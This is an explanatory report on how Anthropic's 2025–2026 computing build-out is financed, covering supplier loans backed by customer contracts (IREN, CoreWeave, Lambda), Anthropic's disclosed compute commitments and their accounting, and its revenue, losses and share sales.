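# How Anthropic's 2025–2026 computing build-out is financed

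## Who pays for AI computing, and how a contract secures a loan

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Training these models and running them for paying users takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips, buildings and power. Anthropic owns little of this compute and rents the rest, mostly under contracts lasting several years. Its suppliers, or their suppliers, raise much of the money for the chips and buildings, often by borrowing. Other companies' debts therefore help finance Anthropic's 2025–2026 expansion, alongside its own spending.

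Borrowing on this scale is fairly new to the industry. The largest technology companies used to pay for most AI construction with cash from their businesses. Over the year to July 2026, Oracle turned to debt, then Meta, then Google, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), which forecasts that AI debt will pass $7 trillion by 2029.

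### The companies in the chain

A typical deal involves five kinds of business. The AI developer, here Anthropic, pays a cloud company for working chips by the hour, month or year. The cloud company may be a giant such as Amazon or Google, or a neocloud, a newer firm such as Lambda, Nscale or CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. It has to cover chips, electricity, staff and rent out of the developer's fees. The rent goes to the data-center owner, who supplies the building and its power connection. The chip maker, most often Nvidia, expects payment long before those fees have covered the price of the chips, so lenders provide cash at the start and are repaid with interest as the fees come in.

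The agreements along this chain vary widely in length. According to measuredai's *Neoclouds*, neoclouds lease their buildings for 10 to 15 years and fill them with chips that command premium prices for two to five years. Companies also take on more than one role. At a site in Nueces County, Texas, the bitcoin miner Hut 8 is developing the building, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda, in which Nvidia has invested, is to supply Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS.

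A lease gives a tenant the use of a building or set of chips for a fixed period in return for rent. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Lenders like that clause because the income that repays the loan doesn't fall when the AI developer uses less computing. If the buyer's promise looks too weak to lend against, a stronger company can add a backstop, a promise to make some or all of the payments if the tenant or borrower does not. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for its smaller customers because it has supported them so widely.

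Backstops are one form of vendor financing, in which a seller gives money or credit support to its customers or their suppliers to help them buy its product. In August 2026 Nvidia announced it was launching financing platforms for compute with six large financial institutions. Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026) put the plan at half a trillion dollars.

### The claim in Signal #75

On 1 September 2026 the newsletter Digjitale argued, in its issue Signal #75, that the build-out is running on credit. It referred to a "GPU landlord" without giving the company's name. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work.)

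Lambda is the lessor. Four days earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*, had relayed a Bloomberg report that Lambda had raised about $1 billion of short-term private debt, arranged by JPMorgan, to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft would lease. Bloomberg's sources were not authorized to discuss the deal publicly, and JPMorgan declined to comment.

This loan finances capacity for Microsoft, not Anthropic. Microsoft is the tenant, and the lenders are counting on its payments. Lambda had already announced a multibillion-dollar contract in November 2025 to supply Microsoft with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. Lambda also supplies Anthropic, but under a separate agreement. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) covered that agreement on the day Signal #75 came out.

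*How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that Lambda closed a $1.008 billion loan on 1 October, at a fixed rate of 6.78%, to equip three deployments for two customers with investment-grade credit. The amount is close to that of the August loan, but the August report mentioned only Microsoft, so these may well be different loans.

The landlord is a poor example of how Anthropic is financed but a good one for the industry, because the same technique finances much of the capacity that AI developers rent. Stanciuc writes that Microsoft "gets the compute without the debt". Microsoft does owe Lambda's lenders nothing, but it owes Lambda years of payments, and without that obligation there would have been no loan. "Running on credit" could therefore mean that an AI company has borrowed, or that its suppliers have borrowed against its promised payments.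 The second sense matters more for Anthropic.

### From signature to repayment

Lambda has not published the terms of its Microsoft loan, but much more is known about similar borrowing by IREN, a bitcoin miner turned AI cloud company. IREN borrowed about $3.65 billion in 2026 to buy chips for Microsoft, and it had to describe the agreements to the US securities regulator.

The financing begins with a customer contract. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to buy five years of dedicated chip services at IREN's campus in Childress, Texas. IREN (2025) put the contract's total value at about $9.7 billion, including a 20% prepayment. IREN agreed to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion.

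The borrower is an IREN subsidiary, IE US Hardware 3 LLC, which also holds the Microsoft contract. It is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. This separation means that lenders to this deal don't have to compete with IREN's other creditors for the chips, and it caps what IREN can lose if the deal goes wrong.

The subsidiary then pledges everything it has. IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists the chips, all the shares in the subsidiary, and the cash due from Microsoft as collateral. IREN itself gives only a limited guarantee, which covers the work of the sister company that manages the equipment. It also covers a shortfall if Microsoft rejects or terminates a batch of capacity and the subsidiary can't make up the difference by selling the chips or renting them to someone else.

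About $1.55 billion of the money borrowed against this security is a delayed-draw term loan, which the subsidiary takes in stages as it buys equipment. It can draw until 29 May 2027 and pays 0.40% a year on the undrawn amount. The other $2.1 billion comes from notes that pay a fixed 5.96% and were sold in a private placement, meaning directly to chosen buyers rather than to the public.

Microsoft's payments then repay the debt. Principal is due in scheduled installments, with the full balance due by 31 December 2031, or earlier if Microsoft pays its final fee before then. The subsidiary must also maintain a debt service coverage ratio, which is available cash divided by the principal and interest due, of at least 1.05. That leaves a minimum cushion of five cents for each dollar due. Early-repayment terms on the delayed-draw loan apply if the ratio stays below 1.10 for six months in a row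 or if borrowing exceeds 65% of cost.

### What the IREN loan paid for

A 20% prepayment on $9.7 billion is $1.94 billion. Together with the $3.65 billion of debt, that comes to $5.59 billion, or 96% of the final chip bill of $5.81 billion. IREN (2026) reported the same share when the financing closed. IREN has to find the other $220 million, approximately.

The 96% covers servers, networking, software and installation, but not the liquid-cooled data centers that IREN had to build to house the equipment, so it is not the share of the whole project that others paid for.

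IREN's debt carries a blended rate of 6.00%, but the company also quotes an "all-in financing cost" of 3.31%. BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN's $3.65B Financing* points out that the lower figure counts Microsoft's prepayment as free money, though it is an advance that IREN repays in computing. That seems right, and since a customer that prepays is lending to its supplier, a count of the credit in these deals should include prepayments. Microsoft provided about a third of the money for the chips before it could use most of them.

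A prepayment also reduces what is left to borrow against. After the $1.94 billion prepayment, Microsoft has about $7.8 billion still to pay over the life of the contract. That is a little over twice the debt, before interest, power and other running costs. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, found that CoreWeave's lenders subtract anything the customer has already paid from the value of a contract, in the loans whose contract-value terms are public.

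### Why lenders look first to the customer's credit

IREN could not have borrowed billions at 6% on its own. The rating agencies Fitch and DBRS rated its loan A and A (low), both comfortably investment grade, because the payments come from Microsoft, which is rated AAA. Fitch's rating for the loan is five notches below Microsoft's AAA, not one as BitcoinMiningStock says. That gap reflects considerable doubt about risks that Microsoft's credit doesn't remove, chiefly that the chips lose value quickly and that IREN may deliver late. The loan is still open to insurers and pension funds, which hold very large sums and whose rules mostly keep them out of anything below investment grade. Companies that don't get an investment-grade rating borrow from private-credit funds and pay far more.

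Lenders could in theory rely on the chips instead, seizing and reselling them if the borrower fails. But chips are much harder to value than a five-year promise to pay from Microsoft. Lenders would have to estimate the chips' residual value, meaning what they are worth when the lease ends. No large stock of AI chips has yet gone through a forced sale, so any figure for 2030 is a guess.

Loan prices in 2026 fit this account. The margins below are percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar lending.

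| Loan | Customers behind it | Rating | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March, $8.5 billion | Meta (reported) | A3 | 2.25 |
| IREN, June, $1.55 billion delayed-draw portion | Microsoft | A / A (low) | 2.25 |
| Lambda, August, $926 million | One investment-grade customer, reportedly Nvidia | Baa2 | 3.00 |
| CoreWeave, May, $3.1 billion | Two customers below investment grade | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.50 |
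| CoreWeave, August, $2.6 billion | Several, on contracts averaging three years | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.50 |

Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) put the Meta contracts behind the March loan at $19 billion or more. Lambda (2026) disclosed the terms of its August loan but did not name the customer. Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* concludes from CoreWeave's three loans that lenders must be pricing the customer's credit and the length of the contract, because the cheapest and most expensive loans differ by 3.25 percentage points despite having the same borrower and the same kind of chips.

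That is mostly persuasive, but the loans are months apart and the market moved in between. CoreWeave's shares roughly halved between their June high and the August closing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company told investors in November that its next investment-grade loan would yield lenders 7 to 7.5%, and Meta is reportedly the customer again. IREN had paid about 6% in June with Microsoft as its customer. Higher benchmark rates may explain some of that gap, but a highly creditworthy customer evidently doesn't determine a loan's price on its own. Demand for the Meta loan was still strong. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reported more than $8 billion in orders.

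Lenders assess buildings in much the same way. The rating agency KBRA rated $14 billion of notes for a Michigan data-center project BBB. It cited leases that restrict the tenant's right to terminate, start the rent on a fixed date and leave little room to reduce it. KBRA said it might raise the rating once the site is running if the tenant's credit has improved.

A customer's credit protects lenders only while the customer has a duty to pay, and in CoreWeave's filed contracts that duty depends on CoreWeave delivering, as Cape Fear Advisors stress. Even an AAA-rated customer can delay the start of payments, as IREN found with Microsoft. IREN handed over the first of four deployments in August 2026, with the other three due later in the year, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft then asked for changes to the network design.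 IREN pushed back its target of more than $4 billion of contracted annual revenue across all its customers from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest, according to a Chinese report of its November earnings call, 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). Management said the extra spending was trivial and that no penalties applied. A delay of a month or two won't endanger this loan.

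### CoreWeave's three-year contracts and five-year loan

IREN's debt ends when Microsoft's payments end. On 10 August 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion delayed-draw loan, again through a subsidiary, that runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. According to CoreWeave (2026), the contracts behind its earlier loans of this type lasted until the debt matured.

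Unlike Lambda's loan, this one appears to involve Anthropic. CoreWeave did not name the customers behind the August loan, but according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), Bloomberg had linked the money to capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading. Anthropic has been a CoreWeave customer since April, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported a multiyear deal.

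Suppose, for illustration, that CoreWeave repays the principal in five equal yearly installments. When the average contract ends after three years, two-fifths of the loan, or about $1.04 billion, is still outstanding, and no customer is obliged to cover it. CoreWeave must then renew the contracts or find new tenants for three-year-old chips. If rents have fallen sharply by then, the new income may not cover the loan payments, and CoreWeave would have to use its own cash or borrow against ageing equipment. Refinancing risk is the danger that no one will lend on terms it can afford. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) treats this two-year gap as the defining feature of the deal.

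CoreWeave presents the gap as good news. It says that lenders have shown confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, and that shorter contracts suit corporate customers and often fetch higher prices. This argument has some merit. If compute is still scarce in 2029, CoreWeave can charge more for the same machines, unlike a supplier locked into a five-year price.

The pricing suggests that lenders were more cautious. Bankers first marketed the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and ended up at 5.5, so the oversubscription CoreWeave reports was at the higher price. The May loan had the same ratings and cost a point less. Once CoreWeave has drawn the whole amount, it will pay about $85 million a year more than it would at the March loan's margin. Lenders also asked for a higher coverage ratio, at least 1.35 compared with 1.05 for IREN's subsidiary.

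Lambda's $926 million loan, by contrast, leaves no lump sum due at the end. The Next Web's *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips*, which uses the figure reported while Lambda was still marketing the loan, explains that it is repaid in full over 4.4 years. Its lenders therefore carry no refinancing risk, though they still depend on the customer paying and Lambda delivering.

CoreWeave's lenders have a parent-company guarantee on the debt, which IREN's lenders mostly lack. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which examines seven of the company's loan agreements, finds that each project's cash ordinarily goes to its own loan first. Because the parent also guarantees the debt, a failure to re-rent the chips would hurt CoreWeave before it hurt the lenders. The value of that guarantee depends on CoreWeave's finances in 2029 and after. At the end of March 2026, the company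 owed $25.15 billion and held $2.24 billion of unrestricted cash.

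## What Anthropic has promised to pay, and when

Anthropic's suppliers can borrow because Anthropic has signed contracts to pay them. Published totals for those contracts range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ mainly because they mix minimums with maximums, stop at different dates and leave out different suppliers.

In September 2026, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported that Anthropic had agreed since October 2025 to pay up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 GW of capacity. The Information attributed the rush to unexpected demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Cowork, its assistant for office work.

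Reuters counted $518 billion in commitments with six partners, most of it not cancellable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to an early draft of Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The draft covered roughly a decade. The totals "up to $517 billion" and "at least $518 billion" are close, but the first is a maximum and the second is a minimum, so they can't be measuring quite the same thing.

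Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company amended it three times in November. The filings are a better guide to what Anthropic has promised to pay than the totals reported in the press, though they also contain several totals.

### Minimums, maximums and estimates

The table lists some of the largest cloud agreements, mostly using the terms Anthropic disclosed in October and November. The Akamai figure comes from Akamai.

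| Supplier | Amount | Term | What the amount means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Maximum; either side can end it early |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Minimum, less any capacity not delivered |
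| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Total commitment |
| Google and others, for extra TPUs | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic's estimate |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. For example, if it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion without getting any computing for it, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

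According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel any parts of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft never delivers. A fall in demand for Claude doesn't give Anthropic the right to cancel.

The SpaceX figure is the most Anthropic would spend if both companies continued the arrangement to the end. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The estimate for extra TPUs is even less certain because, although Anthropic has committed to buy the capacity, the bill depends on how much arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, and the price.

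Press totals have mixed minimum commitments with maximum ones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including "at least $389.9 billion" with Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. But the $389.9 billion isn't a minimum, because it equals the sum of the October filing's minimums for Google ($114.5 billion at that point), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and its $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. Without SpaceX, the minimum for the other three was $269.4 billion. Including chip leases, Kahn's total is as much as $750 billion.

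On the same day, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, published another total of between $542 billion and $567 billion. Forlini added the TPU estimate to $417 billion of deals that Anthropic supposedly signed on 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases at the end of 2025 came to only about $105 billion. The $417 billion more likely covers deals signed after that date, which a company has to describe in its accounts for the previous year.

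The filings also leave unresolved an older report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google over five years, well above the minimum in the October filing and over a shorter period. Zinner declines to call the filing's figure a correction, since the two figures may not cover the same agreements. That seems right, because Google is also one of the suppliers of the extra TPUs, and a reporter who included some of that capacity could easily have arrived at $200 billion.

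Adding up the suppliers Anthropic names gives too low a total, because it doesn't name all of them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the 10 November amendment with the suppliers' own filings and found that Akamai, a US cloud company, names Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic's prospectus never mentions Akamai. The $11.6 billion deal is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year, so Akamai could hardly leave it out of its filings. For Anthropic, the deal is a little over 1% of its total commitments.

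### Why the filing's own totals don't add up

Anthropic divides most of its promises into purchase commitments and leases. A purchase commitment is a fixed or minimum amount that Anthropic must buy, such as the Google minimum. A lease has "not yet commenced" if Anthropic has signed it but hasn't received the chips or building.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the six months to 30 June 2026. These commitments had terms of between one and 20 years. Over the same period, commitments under leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion in minimum obligations.

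These three amounts sum to $832 billion, but that isn't a reliable total because, as Global Data Center Hub warns, the filing's measures overlap. For example, Anthropic and Google signed their contract in March and amended it through October. If the June total includes the original minimum and the later $245 billion includes the whole amended minimum, adding them counts most of the contract twice.

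A single contract can also fall into more than one category. If a cloud company promises a customer a certain amount of computing and sets aside particular machines for it, part of the contract can count as a lease. Adding the supplier's full announced value to Anthropic's lease total would then count that part twice. Payments also reduce what is left to pay, so a contract signed in January adds less to a September total than its announced value.

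Anthropic left the combined total of its purchase commitments and leases blank in its October filing, then filled it in on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a total of about $895.4 billion, including commitments and leases signed after 30 September. Substantially all of it is for compute and infrastructure.

That is $63 billion more than the sum of the three earlier amounts. Double counting would have made the sum too high, so it must also have left out some commitments. These may be leases that had already started by June, which aren't in the $321.4 billion, deals signed at the end of October, or both. Google's minimum alone grew by $6.8 billion in the week between the two filings.

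Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion, or 31%, of the new total, by Sean's calculation. Much of the rest will go to chip lessors, data-center owners and smaller cloud companies, which depend more on borrowed money than the three biggest cloud companies do.

Anthropic raised the total again on 10 November, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. It priced its shares the next day and filed the final prospectus on 19 November, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). The $900.9 billion is best treated as the total on 10 November. The total had moved by $5.5 billion in the eight days before that, so another small change by the final prospectus wouldn't be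 surprising.

Adding Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for the extra TPUs to the $900.9 billion would give a total above $1 trillion, but it could again count the same spending twice. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of the table of contractual commitments in its filing. However, the table also excludes leases that have not yet commenced, and those are part of the $900.9 billion, so that total may include the TPU estimate too.

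### When the money is due

The timing of the payments matters more to Anthropic's lenders and suppliers than the total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion, including that $70.7 billion, to come due before the end of 2030, and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
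|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over $39 billion at an annual rate. The first year's payments are about 1.8 times that, and slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Payments in the following three years run at about three times the current rate of spending.

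The average for 2031 to 2045 is less informative, because payments will probably be much higher at the start of that period than at the end. The Google and Microsoft contracts end in 2033, and the Amazon contract in 2036. Chip leases typically last five years. The obligations that stretch into the 2040s are mostly for buildings and power, since some of Anthropic's power and data-center agreements have initial terms of 20 years.

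Anthropic signs contracts this far ahead because large amounts of compute typically take 12 to 18 months to get. It has underestimated its needs before. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it has too little capacity, and may not earn enough to pay for the capacity if it has too much. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecast, which is cautious only if the forecast is sound.

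Anthropic's payments in the late 2020s, already its largest, could still grow. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that partners run for it. It secures the building and power early and orders many of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. The $900.9 billion therefore probably includes space for chips that Anthropic hasn't yet agreed to lease. Chips cost more than the buildings that house them, so filling that space would add a lot to those payments.

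Late deliveries would delay payments, because a supplier generally can't charge for capacity until it has handed it over. As Sean notes, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late, although it didn't link the delay to Anthropic's contract.

The table of commitments in the amended filing shows much less than Anthropic expected to pay. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the table lists $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. The first two amounts total $34.4 billion over 15 months, but in the same filing Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion over just the first 12 of those months. Leases that had not yet begun and agreements signed after September make up much of the difference.

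### The $213.8 billion that may never fall due

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, was conditional or terminable when Anthropic filed its 2 November amendment. The company defined this part as arrangements that can already be terminated or that can't start until certain conditions are met. The conditions it names are that the other party can secure financing, facilities or regulatory approvals.

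Several suppliers' contracts show what this means in practice:

- Lambda has to secure the lease on its facility. If it fails, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends, which is nearly all of the $35 billion deal that The Next Web reported in September.
- Nscale, a British neocloud, must use its best efforts to obtain financing.
- The chip maker AMD's agreement depends on terms that include pricing and financing.

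All three conditions concern the supply of compute, so none of them excuses Anthropic from paying if it has fewer customers than it hoped. If Lambda can't get its building, Anthropic owes nothing for it but loses the capacity, and may have to find a replacement at a higher price. Anthropic added a warning to the amendment, telling investors that some suppliers rely on outside financing or credit support, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if they lose it.

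The $213.8 billion includes both contracts that a party can terminate and contracts that are waiting for a permit or a loan. Anthropic doesn't give separate amounts for the two, so it is wrong to treat the whole amount as spending that Anthropic could cut in a downturn.

These contracts would also offer little relief soon. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is expected by September 2027, which is 2% of the conditional amount and 6% of the $69.8 billion due that year. The other $65.5 billion is outside the conditional category. Whether lenders finance Lambda, Nscale and others will have little effect on what Anthropic pays in the first year, but a large effect on how much compute it has, and owes for, after that.

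The conditional part seems to exclude later payments to SpaceX, even though either company will be able to end the agreement. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so two months of bills would exceed the $4.3 billion. The word "already" in the definition may explain the exclusion, since neither company could give notice in September 2026.

It is less clear how much of the SpaceX deal the $895.4 billion includes. Cape Fear Advisors put the first year's payments to longer-term suppliers at about $45.8 billion. Subtracting that and the conditional $4.3 billion from $69.8 billion leaves $19.7 billion, or a little over six months at SpaceX's full rate. That would fit a total that includes SpaceX only up to the earliest date Anthropic could leave. If so, the total omits most of the $120.5 billion, and Anthropic will pay considerably more than the calendar suggests if it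 keeps the SpaceX capacity.

### How the promises appear in the accounts

A company that promises to spend $10 billion on computing usually records nothing on its balance sheet at first, though it would record a $10 billion loan as debt the day it borrowed the money. Under US accounting rules, Anthropic describes its purchase commitments in the notes to its accounts and records the cost as suppliers deliver the service. It records a debt only when it has received computing that it hasn't paid for.

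A lease also first appears in the notes to the financial statements. When the landlord or chip owner hands over the building or equipment, Anthropic records an asset for its right to use it and a debt for the rent it still owes. The debt is smaller than the total rent because part of each payment counts as interest. For a five-year lease at $1 billion a year and an interest rate of 7%, with rent due at the end of each year, the opening debt would be about $4.1 billion, and Anthropic would record the remaining $0.9 billion as interest over the life of the lease.

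Totals for lease commitments can therefore depend on whether they include interest. Forlini puts the rent on five-year leases under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Interest would add about $27 billion at the same illustrative rate of 7%.

A computing contract counts as a lease rather than a service if the customer controls particular equipment. If Anthropic has exclusive use of specified racks of chips and decides what they do, the contract probably contains a lease. If a cloud company can supply the same computing from any of its machines, Anthropic is buying a service. A lease can therefore add billions to Anthropic's reported debt when a service contract with the same payments over five years would add none.

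A contract whose conditions have not yet been met, such as Lambda's, also stays in the notes, and nothing from it goes on the balance sheet until the supplier has met them and begun to deliver.

As of June, the $321.4 billion of unstarted leases was due to begin between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic's reported debts will therefore rise steeply over the next two years even if it signs nothing new. By comparison, it spent $482 million buying property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

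## What Anthropic pays from revenue and share sales

Anthropic's own money for computing comes from customers' payments to use Claude and from selling shares to investors. In the first nine months of 2026, customer payments covered the company's running costs in cash. Most of the money from share sales is still unspent, but the bills due from 2027 are far larger than anything Anthropic has paid so far.

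Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Compute costs also rose steeply, but more slowly than revenue for most of the past two years.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | About $2.3 billion | About 200% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $2.0 billion | About 148% |
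| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

The approximate figures are calculated from 2025 revenue in Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026), and from ratios and growth rates that Zinner, Cape Fear Advisors and 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) took from the filings.

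In the first half of 2026, compute costs were 55% of revenue. Anthropic attributes the improvement from 2025 to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. That cost didn't change with demand during the period, so extra sales raised revenue without adding much to costs. If sales fell, Anthropic would still owe the committed amount, and compute would take up a larger share of revenue.

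In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the previous quarter, while its revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar spent on compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

### The third-quarter operating loss

An operating profit or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

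The first of these is a cash cost. Demand was higher than Anthropic expected, so it rented capacity at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The $5.0 billion is rent that made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic will keep paying it until cheaper capacity arrives. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, calls it a charge, which makes it sound like a one-off. However, only the premium over the long-term price counts as the cost of underestimating demand, because Anthropic would have had to pay something for those chips anyway.

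Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

The donation charge used no cash. Adding back that charge and about $1.1 billion of other excluded costs, mainly share-based pay, turns the loss into an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion. That is slightly more than in the second quarter, but the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. The adjusted figure is more useful than the loss for judging whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers, but investors have good reason to distrust adjusted profits because paying staff in shares dilutes everyone else's holding.

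Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $3.9 billion for the first half, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter, when Anthropic had an operating loss.

### Why the first-half net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's operating loss in the first half was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms.

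Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into ten million shares. At $100 a share, the note is worth about $1 billion. If the share price rises to $300, the investor can claim shares worth $3 billion, and a company that carries the note at its current value must record a $2 billion loss. The company pays no cash for that loss. When the investor converts, the company hands over shares and the debt disappears.

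This kind of loss therefore grows when investors think Anthropic is doing better. Mowshowitz makes this point about the first half and regards the notes as effectively converted already. That is fair as far as cash goes, but the notes still cost existing shareholders something, because noteholders get shares for much less than a new investor would pay.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the third quarter, when changes in the value of the notes and other financial instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss, 财经网 reports. By the end of September, Anthropic had lost $156.2 billion since its founding, including $135.1 billion from note revaluations. The remaining $21 billion or so is a better measure of what the business has lost, although it also includes non-cash costs.

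### How little Anthropic buys outright

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, equal to about four and a half days of its compute and infrastructure costs at the third-quarter rate. IREN's chips for a single Microsoft contract cost twelve times that $482 million.

It is also about 0.05% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments, though it covers six months and the commitments cover nearly two decades. OpenAI needs more capital up front than Anthropic because it buys more of its chips and servers directly, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

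A small equipment budget doesn't make Anthropic's computing cheap, because suppliers recover the price of the chips through their fees.

### The share sales

Anthropic raised much less from share sales in 2025 than in 2026. It raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and $13 billion that September at $183 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion. Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) that it raised a further $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

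By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total before its IPO and still had $131 billion. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June.

The flotation, Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, closed on 20 November 2026 at $83 a share. On the same day seven companies, several of them suppliers, bought shares at that price in a private placement. Anthropic (2026) gave the number of shares in each part of the deal:

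| Part of the deal | Shares | Amount at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103.4 million | $91.58 billion |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23.6 million | $1.96 billion |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.00 billion |
| **Whole deal** | **1,440.3 million** | **$119.54 billion** |
| **Anthropic's part** | **1,416.6 million** | **$117.58 billion** |

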